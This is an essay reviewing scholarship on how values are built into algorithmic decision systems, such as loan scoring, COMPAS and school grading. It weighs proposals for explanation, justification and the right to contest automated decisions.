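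Predictive parity has a different weakness. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and Jacobs and Wallach object that this counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a label can predict arrest equally well for both groups and still overstate how many Black defendants commit new crimes. The error rates have the same problem because they are calculated from the same arrests.

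Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova still found unequal error rates at a higher one. She also cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the reasoning used for the loan, a ratio of 2.6 would justify a high-risk label for anyone with at least a 28 percent chance of reoffending (1 / 3.6). At a ratio of 15, a 6 percent chance would be enough (1 / 16).

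Jacobs and Wallach argue that this debate was always about values, and that conducting it in mathematics shut out the people with the most at stake. They seem right about the choice of measure. But the mathematics was useful too, because it showed that no court could meet a demand for both measures.

### Measurement as hidden governance

Jacobs treats the assumptions behind a measurement as decisions that govern people. Whoever defines creditworthiness partly decides who can buy a house. The word "decision" may suggest too much deliberation, since the designers of Universal Credit may never have thought about paydays. But an institution can be answerable for an assumption it never noticed, especially if it could easily have checked it.

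In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan apply the idea to public agencies. Agencies often buy software through a process that gives the public no say in its design, so a vendor's definition can become public policy. Their example is EVAAS, a product that estimates the quality of teachers from changes in their students' test scores. School districts that use these estimates to decide whom to fire have adopted a theory of good teaching, whether or not anyone debated it. Jacobs and Mulligan would open some of these choices to public input, including any that involve turning a vague legal term into a number or favoring one kind of error over another.

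Jacobs and Wallach adapt social scientists' standard ways of testing a measure for this purpose. One test is whether the measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a model of this kind one year and 96 the next. Another test is whether the measure agrees with other evidence. Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents.

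Jacobs and Wallach also evaluate a measure by what happens when people use it, which they call *consequential validity*. Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores have a reason to teach to the test, which makes the scores a worse guide to good teaching. Jacobs admits that this is not obviously a question about validity. A measure could be accurate and still have bad effects, and deciding which effects are bad requires a view about what schools are for. The other validity tests check a measure against what its designers had in mind, so they can't show whether the designers had the right thing in mind.

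Recent work extends these ideas to the testing of AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that grade the output of other models. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments describe AI tests in the language of technical standards. Standards bodies earn trust by consulting experts and affected groups, whereas the companies that sell AI often design the tests themselves. Passing the bar exam is also only limited evidence that a model can do a lawyer's work. The danger for a decision subject is that she will object to what a test measured and the institution will answer by pointing to a good result.

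*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea of inductive risk to a research competition in which models poorly predicted how people's lives would go. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may give up useful tools. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, agencies may misdirect public money and harm the people it was meant for. Even judging whether prediction works in general therefore involves weighing one kind of mistake against another.

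*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that researchers can make a black box interpretable by checking its outputs against criteria they specify, without examining its inner workings. Researchers did something similar in the hospital study when they compared risk scores with patients' health. Such a check can uncover a bad target that no explanation of the model's workings would reveal, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

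### Are some of these choices purely technical?

Some of a developer's work has nothing to do with values, although developers may say this about most of it. Decisions stay the same when developers record income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars and adjust the formula to match, or when they make a program faster without changing the scores it produces.

Other choices also look harmless but affect people. Least squares, the method used to fit the toy formula, gives one error of 0.4 the same weight as sixteen errors of 0.1. That is a judgement about which errors are worse, though it may seldom matter much. Training also starts from a random number. Nobody prefers one number to another on principle, but letting chance settle close cases is a value judgement.

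A more serious objection is that the prediction can be separated from the decision. Some philosophers answered Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. On this view, the modeller's estimate of 0.78 is technical, and values enter only when a manager sets the threshold. The separation is useful in practice, since an applicant can dispute a threshold more easily if it isn't hidden in the model.

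The estimate still depends on values, because the modeller has to decide when it is reliable enough to report, and the stakes affect that decision. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that a 75 percent estimate that a patient has terminal cancer could require more tests than a 75 percent estimate that she has flu. Someone also has to choose what to estimate. The hospital software estimated costs accurately, but the choice to estimate costs caused the harm. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that philosophers increasingly accept a role for values within science, and argues that in any case nobody can avoid them when choosing policies under uncertainty.

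If nearly every choice could involve values, a reviewer needs a way to tell which ones deserve attention. One way is to swap a choice for another that is equally defensible on technical grounds and see whose decisions change. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the target, and the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled. The method shows whether a choice matters, but not which option is right. It also requires data that an organization may not have. The hospital had health records for patients the software had passed over, but a lender testing a lower threshold doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid.

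## Does explaining a rule show that the rule is justified?

Showing that a choice built into a system is right requires defending it, and an explanation of the finished model doesn't do that. Yet people often feel able to judge a rule as soon as they understand it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people move from description to judgement by intuition, usually without acknowledging it, and that intuition is often inadequate for this.

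### How intuition fills the gap

Selbst and Barocas separate two problems that people calling for explanation tend to conflate. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head what it will do with a given input. A model is *nonintuitive* if people can see which relationships it relies on but can't make sense of them. Interpretable models and post hoc methods address only inscrutability.

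Even a very simple model can be nonintuitive. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) mentions online lenders that track how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Suppose the toy lender finds that applicants who capitalize properly repay more often, and adds 0.03 to their scores. An applicant who typed her name in lower case scores 0.78, and the lender tells her that capitals would have raised her score to 0.81. She can check the sum, but she still doesn't know why capitalization predicts repayment, or whether it should affect who gets a loan.

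Intuition can sometimes reveal a problem with a rule. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia risk predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Anyone who knows a little about the two conditions can see that something is wrong. Patients with asthma had in fact done better, but only because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. Selbst and Barocas ask what doctors would have made of a model that relied on skin cancer instead. The link could have been real even though it would have matched no explanation the doctors knew.

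People also too easily find stories that make a rule seem sensible. In a well-known test of LIME, researchers found that a model told wolves from huskies largely by whether there was snow in the picture. The reason seems obvious, since wolves live in snowy places, but a story linking snow to huskies would have sounded just as good. Two authors who wrote about the test disagreed, while writing their article, about which animal went with the snow and had to look it up.

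Some legal scholars would require the relationships used in automated decisions to make intuitive sense. Pauline Kim discusses a finding that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people make active, informed choices. Kim would make it illegal to use a relationship like this if doing so disadvantages a protected group and nobody can give a sensible explanation for the relationship. The rule would stop employers from relying on unexplained stand-ins for race, but it would also favour whoever is best at inventing plausible explanations. Selbst and Barocas add that the rule could forbid the use of a strange factor that makes decisions fairer.

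### Asking how the model came about

They propose asking instead why the rules are what they are. The model's formula reveals little about this, so answering requires records of the values and constraints behind the project, how these shaped the model's development, and how people use its output. A lender, for example, might want to avoid defaults, to make as much profit as possible, or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. It might automatically reject everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 percent, or have a loan officer review anyone between 40 and 60 percent.

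Selbst and Barocas imagine Black applicants suing a lender whose model uses social media data and produces a racial gap in approvals. When a lawyer asks the lead engineer what the data have to do with creditworthiness, she can only say that they predict it. Under a rule like Kim's, the lender would lose at that point. With good records, she might show that her team tested the model with and without the data, and that including them narrowed the racial gap. That would be a reason to use the data even if nobody knows why they predict repayment.

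She might instead show that more intuitive facts would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas don't think either answer settles the case, and they find the argument from cost harder to assess. The records show what the lender saved and who was worse off as a result, but somebody still has to decide whether the saving was worth it. They also accept that some models will remain hard to judge no matter how well developers document them.

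In other disputes, anyone can condemn how a model is used without knowing how it works. A predatory lender, for example, could use an accurate forecast of defaults to find people in underserved neighbourhoods who will accept interest rates far above what their risk warrants.

### Justified to whom, and by what standard?

Documentation is of little use until someone judges it by some standard. According to Binns, a bank is accountable to an applicant if it must justify its conduct to her and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. The bank might cite its model's past success or the science behind its psychometric test, and she might reject either. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, one person with unusual views can veto even the most accurate and ethical system.

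Binns would settle such conflicts by *public reason*, the idea in political philosophy that rules for everyone must be justified by principles that all reasonable people can accept. Equality of opportunity is plausibly such a principle, but a religious doctrine is not. A bank that can say only that a neural network produced its decision may fail this requirement because it has offered no such justification. The requirement applies to decision subjects too. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes the bias. A tenant who loses that advantage has no valid complaint, because he can't defend the advantage on grounds that others share.

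Public reason is better at ruling out bad reasons than at choosing between decent ones. The toy lender can defend its 0.80 threshold as prudent, while an applicant can defend 0.71 as the threshold that also takes into account her loss if she is wrongly refused. Both appeal to values that most people share. Binns does not say which principles should settle the disagreement, and expects them to emerge from reflection among equal citizens.

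Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, are more specific. They want institutions to tell the public what a system's goals are and why they are valuable, how developers made the goals measurable, how well the system performs and on what test data, and whether the same model is applied to everyone. For example, an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose has to define a lost customer. It could count everyone who brings in no revenue for a year, or leave out those who still fly on free promotional tickets. The airline would have to say which definition it chose and why.

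Loi and colleagues' main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor would disclose that its system maximizes the share of correct matches, which treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. It would also disclose that it measures fairness by equal error rates across race and gender groups. Security experts could then object to weighting the two errors equally, ethicists to the measure of fairness, and campaigners to racial bias in the database of suspects. All three would be disputing values embedded in the design, which Loi and colleagues think are there whether or not the developers consider them. Explaining why the system stopped one fan would reveal very little about these choices.

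Loi and colleagues also address people whom a good system misjudges. They borrow John Rawls's idea that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions, whatever those shares turn out to be. If a lender's design is defensible and the lender applies the model consistently, its refusals are justified even when the applicant would have repaid. An applicant might accept this and still ask for an exception. The researchers compare this to a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son. An exception for one person is arbitrary, and exceptions for everyone who wants one would defeat the system's purpose.

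This reply doesn't settle the case of the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital. She could ask the lender to ignore missed payments for everyone who was in hospital at the time, and the lender could apply that rule consistently. This would be a change to the design, so whether the refusal is fair to her depends partly on whether anyone will consider her proposal.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the people they decide about. Automated systems give a few people power over many. Even if those few use their power well, they must also follow proper procedures and have the right to use it, and the public must be able to check both. Lazar imagines a town that secretly deputises 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names.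 A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter can't show that he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that he has none.

For this reason, Lazar denies that a justification can replace an explanation. A justification may show that a decision was right, but the public also needs to know how officials reached it and who authorised them. People may need an explanation most when the decision was wrong and no justification exists. The demands for explanation and justification still overlap a good deal, because the explanations Lazar calls for would reveal the "innumerable subtle value judgements" in a system's design so that citizens can object to them. A private company that merely operates with the community's permission must show that it has this permission, but it may not have to meet the full procedural standards.

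In *Beyond Transparency* (an undated manuscript from 2025 or later), Pamuk argues that Binns's standard of reasonableness leaves citizens too little to decide, and that Lazar's procedural standards are better suited to agencies that apply existing laws than to systems that create new winners and losers. Pamuk asks officials for a *system-level justification*, in which they defend what a system optimizes, how its developers trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Officials may appeal to partisan values, which the public may reject.

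One of Pamuk's cases is an American policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoking their visas. A student might learn from a counterfactual explanation which phrases led to her visa being revoked. Other students would learn to avoid those phrases, and the government would gain more control over what they say. A system-level justification would have to include how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they trained the system on, and how many mistaken revocations the government will accept to avoid missing one sympathiser.

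Pamuk also describes the algorithm that the British government used to award A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. This explanation let people trace the damage to those aims. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk argues that the algorithm broke no law, so legal standards alone would not have ruled it out.

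The case is weaker evidence for system-level justification than it may seem. Students knew what grades they had expected and could easily compare results with classmates, so they might have protested whatever the government said about its aims. People refused a loan rarely know one another, and most don't know what decision they should have received.

| Proposal | Who should receive the account | What it has to defend | Standard |
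|---|---|---|---|
| Binns | The decision subject | The system's design and outputs | Principles that all reasonable people can accept |
| Loi and colleagues | The public, judging impartially | The design and its consistent use | Values open to debate and revision |
| Lazar | The political community or its representatives | The way people use power, and their right to it | Legitimacy and proper authority |
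| Pamuk | Citizens who can hold officials to account | The system's aims, training and social effects | Whatever standards politics produces |

Binns would have the toy lender answer to the applicant, while Loi and colleagues would have it publish its design even if nobody complained. Lazar might ask it only to show that it has permission to operate. Pamuk writes about governments, but a private lender has no voters who could remove it.

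### Good reasons and actual reasons

*Justifiability and AI*, which Babic and Cohen wrote with Julian Savulescu, argues that a justification need not contain the reasons that actually produced a decision. The paper distinguishes *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which make the act right, and holds that a justification needs only normative reasons. An appeals judge, for example, checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to find out what the trial judge was really thinking.

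Babic, Cohen and Savulescu suggest that an automated system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical defence of how its use distributes benefits and harms. If the system is also reliable, they think people can trust it without understanding it. Millions of people take paracetamol because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs, even though nobody fully knows how it relieves pain. Similarly, a black box that allocates donor organs should be judged by whether the resulting pattern is fair, which explaining how the model works can't show.

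One argument that understanding doesn't guarantee trust uses an imagined algorithm for allocating organs, which is transparent and otherwise fair but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But the example is also a good argument for transparency, because people could discover the absurd factor only by looking at how the algorithm works. If the algorithm had been opaque, the hospital might have defended its overall pattern of allocation in good faith, and nobody would have thought to compare owners of red sports cars with everyone else.

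Accepting any sound reason, whether or not it was the actual one, can also hide discrimination. Babic and Cohen illustrated this earlier with the judge who cites a lack of remorse only when sentencing Black defendants. A defence of the whole distribution of sentences would expose this judge, but only if someone compared the sentences by race. It is therefore much safer to accept such reasons in a defence of a whole system than in a letter to one refused applicant.

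*Justifiability and AI* leaves open whether software should ever write justifications. A program that writes a justification for every decision another model makes will also write them for its mistakes. An applicant may catch the error if the justification mentions a debt she doesn't have, but one that is plausible and wrong may persuade her not to challenge the decision.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want people to receive both a description of how the system works and an account of the values behind it. They say a justification should set out norms, include several points of view, invite opposition, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. Their examples concern a system for rating Austrian jobseekers' employability, which the authorities halted in 2020. One information sheet gives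 arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the employment agency said guided the system's development.

The arguments would help a jobseeker to object, whereas the list of principles shows her only how the agency sees itself. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet that describes whether the system meets the principles in practice. This would help if someone other than the agency wrote the sheet.

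They also expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. They cite a system for distributing donated food, where people who had helped choose the software's priorities became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. Their acceptance is some evidence that the rule was reasonable, because they had a say in it. Acceptance from someone who has only read an agency's account of its own good intentions is much weaker evidence. Yurrita and colleagues warned that explanations can make a system seem fairer than it is, and a well-written justification could do so even more easily.

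### Can institutions be trusted to justify themselves?

An institution that writes its own justification has an incentive to leave out whatever would embarrass it. It can also mislead people without meaning to. The maker of the hospital software that predicted costs could have truthfully announced that the software was meant to find patients with complex health needs and that its predictions were accurate. These statements would have reassured people without revealing the racial bias.

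Design publicity would have made that problem easier to find, because the manufacturer would have had to disclose that it used cost to represent need. Outsiders could then have asked whether cost was a good measure for every group. But to check, they would still have needed the manufacturer or hospital to share patients' health records. A justification is therefore more credible if it contains claims that other people can test and those people have the data to do so.

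The records that Selbst and Barocas recommend also offer some protection, because a developer who writes down the alternatives and her reasons for rejecting them at the time will find it harder to invent better reasons later. But she may write with a future lawsuit in mind and omit the options that would look worst in court.

Loi and colleagues want institutions to commit publicly to a position that others can attack, so that the design can improve as public understanding does. They do not expect anyone's justification to be complete or beyond correction. This is a sensible response to self-serving accounts, and also to reasonable disagreement about values, since nobody has to claim to have the final answer. But the lender has to use some threshold in the meantime. If debate never settles the choice between 0.71 and 0.80, the lender's own figure stays in force by default.

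### Do people need to know the answer already?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, raises a more basic objection to requiring explanations from AI. He argues that an explanation helps people judge a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her use of capital letters can't judge the refusal unless she knows whether capital letters ought to count. But if people already have a list of acceptable considerations, he adds, they can write it into conventional software and don't need machine learning. He would first decide which decisions require an explanation, such as loan refusals, and not use machine learning for them.

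One reply is that a list of acceptable considerations is not yet a rule. A lender and its customers might agree that income and missed payments should count, but still need past records to estimate how strongly each predicts repayment. The toy lender's 0.01 and 0.04 came from such records. Machine learning can therefore be useful even if people have approved every feature in advance.

People also don't need a complete list of considerations to recognize a bad one. Doctors didn't have to write down in advance that asthma must not count as protection against pneumonia. People can assess an unfamiliar factor even if it isn't on anyone's list. In the social media example, the engineer could defend using the data by showing that it narrowed the racial gap, even though nobody had an opinion about the data beforehand.

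Robbins is still right that an explanation can't supply the standard by which people judge it. The applicant may learn that one missed payment counts against her as much as a $4,000 drop in income, but to call that excessive she needs some idea of how much it should count. *Justifiability and AI* takes up Robbins's suggestion that the need for an explanation depends on the decision itself, whoever or whatever makes it, and presents justification as a way to meet that need. A lender that justified its rule would tell the applicant why it thinks a missed payment matters so much, and she could then compare its reasons with her own.

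### Having reasons and being able to answer them

Suppose the toy lender publishes a full justification. The lender says it aims to lend profitably, predicts repayment because unpaid loans lose money, and sets its threshold at 0.80 because a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns. The applicant with a score of 0.78 notices that this calculation leaves out her losses. This gives her a much better objection than a breakdown of her score could have. But the lender has no duty to read her objection, and the next applicant with the same score will also be refused.

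On Binns's definition, this lender is not accountable to her, because accountability includes a possible sanction. Pamuk also insists on forums where people can question officials and put pressure on them, such as public hearings, legislative scrutiny and protest. A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how little disclosure may achieve without such forums. The tool scores the risk of maltreatment for children reported to the authorities. The county released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black or poor families. In Pamuk's view, the county never defended its aims and trade-offs in a forum that could reach the families most affected, so the argument stayed among experts.

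A justification can still strengthen a challenge by giving people a commitment to hold the institution to. Kolářová and Schmude give the example of an organization that claims its algorithm is neutral about race. Someone who receives a decision that looks racially biased should have an easy way to trigger a review. They add that institutions, not the people subject to their decisions, should be responsible for making sure the decisions are legitimate.

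Such a review helps with only some objections. If the organization has broken its promise of neutrality, a reviewer can say so and correct the decision. The loan applicant, however, thinks the lender's published rule is itself unfair. A reviewer whose only job is to check decisions against that rule will confirm that 0.78 is below the 0.80 threshold. To consider her objection, the reviewer would need the authority to question the threshold.

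## Why make the ability to challenge the goal in place of explanation?

A lender could let a reviewer question its threshold and still send letters that explain very little, or it could explain every refusal in detail and let nobody question anything. Several writers think regulators and researchers have put too much faith in explanation. Their reasons differ, and not all of them support individual challenge as the alternative.

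### A right that few people can use

In 2017, much of the press and many academics thought that the European Union's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale warned that the search for such a right could encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy but are no better off. They compared it to online consent, where visitors accept privacy policies that hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate, and their click serves mainly to legitimize whatever the company does with the data. A lender that attached a page of feature weights to every refusal could similarly claim to be open without changing a single decision.

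Edwards and Veale (2018) argue in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a right to explanation leaves the work to the individual. Europeans could already ask companies for the personal data held about them, but such requests took a lot of time and persistence. The people who used them effectively were mainly journalists and insiders who knew how a company organized its data. Edwards and Veale expected even fewer people to use a right to explanation.

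An explanation may also fail to reveal what is wrong. Developers seldom write discrimination into a model on purpose, so its inputs and weights can look harmless, and the bias may appear only when someone compares the model's results for many people. The hospital software that predicted costs had this kind of flaw. Edwards and Veale also mention political adverts that social media platforms show only to selected voters. Volunteers tried to track these adverts during a British election with a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe, but the volunteers were not representative of voters and their count was very incomplete.

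Another problem is that an explanation usually comes after the harm. Edwards and Veale point out that American risk scores had disadvantaged Black defendants for years before the pattern became apparent.

These objections also apply to an individual right of challenge. Appealing takes time and persistence, and a person who appeals sees only her own case and can act only after she has been refused. Edwards and Veale therefore want organizations to build better systems from the start, and regulators and campaign groups to review whole systems instead of only fighting single decisions on people's behalf. They don't propose to swap one individual right for the other.

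Edwards and Veale discuss several ways to do this. Organizations could assess a system's likely effects before launching it, although these assessments need not be public and mainly help developers and regulators. Independent bodies could certify the software or the organization that uses it. But such bodies often depend on fees from the firms they certify, and the privacy seal provider TrustE long overlooked its members' data breaches. Campaign groups could bring complaints for people who lack the time or knowledge, but they would need access to the models and data. Edwards and Veale suggest providing this through secure depositories, like the facilities where national statistics offices let outside researchers analyse sensitive records. They would also keep individual rights alongside these measures.

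### Questioning a system while using it

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue that explanation leaves professionals as passive recipients of a system's results, and leaves questioning to a separate process, through an appeal or a procedure for exceptions. A contestable system would let professionals question it during ordinary use and would learn from their questions.

Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, use the example of *predictive coding*, software that learns to predict which documents lawyers should hand over during litigation and which they should withhold. Each side may have to give the other its relevant documents, and a large company can have too many emails for anyone to read. Mulligan and Kluttz interviewed people who sell these systems and legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them, because little evidence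 existed on how professionals work with such tools.

Suppose engineers at a car company used the code name "Bluebird" for a faulty brake, and a lawyer's document review software rates their emails as irrelevant. A list of the words that lowered each score may help the lawyer notice the mistake, but she then has to raise it with the vendor, or the other side may raise it with a judge months later. With a contestable system, she could mark one Bluebird email as relevant, see how the scores of similar emails change, and let the software learn from her correction.

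Kluttz and colleagues would also have professionals set thresholds themselves, instead of working with a default they may not see. If the lawyer lowers the threshold for relevance, she reads more useless emails but misses fewer important ones. She is changing a judgement about which errors matter, not just correcting an output.

The design principles come from Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a machine-learning tool for assessing and training psychotherapists. They worried that managers might use its scores as a blunt measure of performance, harming therapists and patients. They recommended introducing such a tool in stages, with expert users who can give feedback. Users should be able to break down a summary score and trace it back through the system's reasoning. They should also be able to ask questions and record disagreements, so that harmful patterns are noticed.

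Tracing a score back through the reasoning is a form of explanation. Kluttz and colleagues suggest building LIME into an interactive system, along with Google's What-If Tool, which lets users edit the data and see how a model's output changes. They want regulators to move away only from fixed explanations that users can't respond to.

Kluttz and colleagues base part of their case against explanation on Miller's review of more than 200 articles, which found that the explanations people give one another are causal, contrastive, selective and social. They argue that machine learning fits this pattern poorly. A model for breast cancer risk might use 500 features, for example, and the few worth mentioning could differ from one patient to the next. They conclude that people need something stronger than explanation. But a doctor who wants to challenge the model's prediction also has to find the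 few features that matter, so contestable design doesn't remove the difficulty.

An earlier version of *Shaping Our Tools* made the argument about software that advises doctors. Doctors, like lawyers, can overrule the software they use, but a borrower who is refused a loan can't overrule the lender's. Kluttz and colleagues hope that contestability will also help people subject to automated decisions, but the designs they describe are for experts. A lender could adapt the idea by letting loan officers record that an applicant missed a payment while in hospital, and by checking how often they overrule the score for that reason. The applicant would benefit if the officer took her side, but this would give her no power to challenge the score herself.

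### When nobody can explain the system

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, treats the ability to challenge decisions as a fallback for when explanation isn't possible. Walmsley distinguishes *outward* transparency, which is honesty about a system's purpose, guiding values and capabilities, from *functional* transparency about its inner workings. Any organization can be outwardly transparent, but functional transparency may be impossible for a model that learned its rules from an enormous dataset. Walmsley tentatively suggests that the ability to contest such a model's outputs may be an acceptable substitute, since people can object that a decision is wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it.

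People could object to the way Google Translate assigned gender without looking inside the model. The Turkish pronoun "o" doesn't indicate gender, but the software used to translate "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and the equivalent sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". Google now offers more than one translation. However, users could test as many sentences as they liked, and anyone who knew Turkish could see what was wrong, whereas a refused borrower sees one result and has no correct answer to compare it with. Walmsley acknowledges a similar difficulty with discrimination, which is easier to detect in statistics than in a single decision that an institution can defend with a plausible argument.

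Walmsley describes three ways to make opaque systems contestable. A person can review the output, developers can ask users during testing whether results seem accurate and fair, and the software can learn from challenges as a music service learns from songs that listeners dislike. Learning from every challenge would work badly in court, where nearly every defendant would say her risk score was too high. Walmsley suggests learning instead from how often parole boards overrule the software, or from loans that borrowers repaid despite an unfavorable prediction. The toy lender would get repayment feedback only about people it approved.

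The ability to challenge is a fallback for when a model's outputs can't be explained. A lender's target and threshold belong with the purposes and values that Walmsley says an organization can simply be honest about. The lender can tell someone who objects to them what she needs to know even if nobody understands its model, so she doesn't need challenge as a substitute for explanation.

Sometimes the lack of an explanation is itself a ground for challenge. Edwards and Veale describe a 1993 Scottish case about compensation for land that a public authority had bought compulsorily. A complex computer system had calculated one of the figures in the valuation, and the tribunal had little evidence of how. It did not try to find out more and was inclined to disregard the figure. The system's opacity was a disadvantage to whoever relied on it, but only because the tribunal could disregard its output.

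### Explaining what the data mean

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt is less willing to accept a substitute for explanation. According to Kluttz and colleagues, she reads the GDPR as making any algorithmic decision that seriously affects people unlawful unless they can both understand and contest it. They add that the regulation may require much less.

Hildebrandt argues that institutions have a duty to explain automated decisions because people must be able to contest them, which is essential to the rule of law. Governments and companies have to act within the law, so a person affected by a decision needs to find out whether it had a lawful basis. An account of what caused the decision isn't enough. If a judge convicts someone because the judge's breakfast was bad and the judge's wife has left, that may be the true explanation, but it isn't a legal reason, and an appeal court would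 overturn the conviction.

Hildebrandt also doubts that a model's mathematics gives people the understanding they need. She prefers *explication*, a term she takes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz for an account of what people's actions mean. Describing a wink as a rapid contraction of the muscles around the eye is accurate but leaves out what the wink means. For automated decisions, explication would focus on the stand-ins that developers choose for things in the world. Even someone counting the cups in a building first has to decide whether a small glass of espresso counts as one.

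The toy lender made such a decision when it counted a payment missed in hospital the same as one missed through carelessness. Hildebrandt wants people to be able to contest and help determine the meaning that institutions give to their actions. Being able to do this addresses embedded values more directly than being able to correct an output. It still leaves the difficult question of who decides when the applicant and the lender disagree about what a missed payment means.

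| Proposal | Who gains power | What they can challenge | Role left for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Veale | Regulators and groups acting for the public | Whole systems, especially their accuracy and bias | One tool among several |
| Kluttz and colleagues | Mainly professional users | Outputs, and some values such as thresholds | Part of an interactive design |
| Walmsley | Decision subjects, users and human reviewers | Mostly single outputs | Valuable where possible |
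| Hildebrandt | Decision subjects | The legal basis of a decision and the meaning given to data | A means to challenge |

### Can people challenge what they don't understand?

People can't object to a rule they have never heard of, which suggests that challenge depends on explanation. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation how explanation and challenge are related. The experts came from European universities and public institutions, and some had helped to develop the EU's AI Act. In online interviews of about 90 minutes, each expert sorted 40 cards into categories of their own. The cards described ways to explain or contest decisions, such as "Requesting new decisions".

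The experts then considered a real system, the statistical model that France's family benefits agency, CAF, uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation, or roughly 1 in 130. The researchers asked the experts to advise both an imaginary claimant whom the model had flagged and the agency itself. Finally, the experts discussed a map of 648 academic papers on explaining and contesting AI.

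Many of the experts saw explanation as a prerequisite for challenge. "Contesting presupposes understanding," one said, and another valued explainability only because it makes challenge easier. But they used "explanation" in two senses. *Descriptive explainability* covers how a system works, while *normative explainability* covers the norms and reasons behind its decisions and use, and so is close to justification.

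Even a good explanation might not help the claimant. One expert thought the claimant "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators counted against people like her and she could hardly do anything about them. If the agency had followed all its rules, she might have no grounds to contest her own case. An explanation of the pattern of decisions could still show that the policy was bad and give people grounds to contest the whole system. Several experts thought individual explanations and challenges would achieve little until someone dealt with the underlying policy, and they saw more promise in collective action.

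These are opinions from well-placed people, and the study did not test whether claimants with explanations challenge decisions more successfully. The experts knew much more about explanation than about challenge. They often grouped cards under headings like "transparency" but rarely made a group for contestability itself, and several didn't know the research on it. So they may have underestimated how much people can achieve without an explanation. Schmude and colleagues cite an experiment in which counterfactual explanations revealed inconsistencies in a system, which led people to challenge it. In the earlier study of Kim's loan, explanations alone did not lead people to question the process as a whole.

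Only some challenges require an explanation first. Suppose the toy lender's applicant earns $36,000, but her file says $32,000. She can send her payslips and ask for a correction without knowing the formula. With the correct income, she would score 0.82 and get the loan. She only needs to know that lenders consider income, which she could guess.

The applicant could not guess that the lender's threshold is 0.80, or that the lender ignored her losses when choosing it. Challenges to values therefore depend on explanation more than many challenges to outputs do. This is a problem for critics who want people to challenge values instead of receiving explanations, although the applicant needs an explanation of the rule, not of her score.

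### Checking a decision against rules

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) accepts that people need an explanation to judge whether a decision is worth contesting. But it argues that explanations can't settle the contest, because knowing how a system reached a decision doesn't tell you whether the decision broke any rules. Someone has to check the explanation against the rules, and the result may depend on how accurate and detailed the explanation is.

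They propose that every contestable system come with a *compliance contract*, a list of legal and other requirements precise enough for a computer to check. Lawyers and developers would identify the laws and policies that apply, turn vague phrases into measurable limits, and then write these in a formal language. When somebody contests a decision, the organization would use its records to check whether the system met the requirements when it made that decision. If the software has changed since the decision, the organization would have to check the version that made it.

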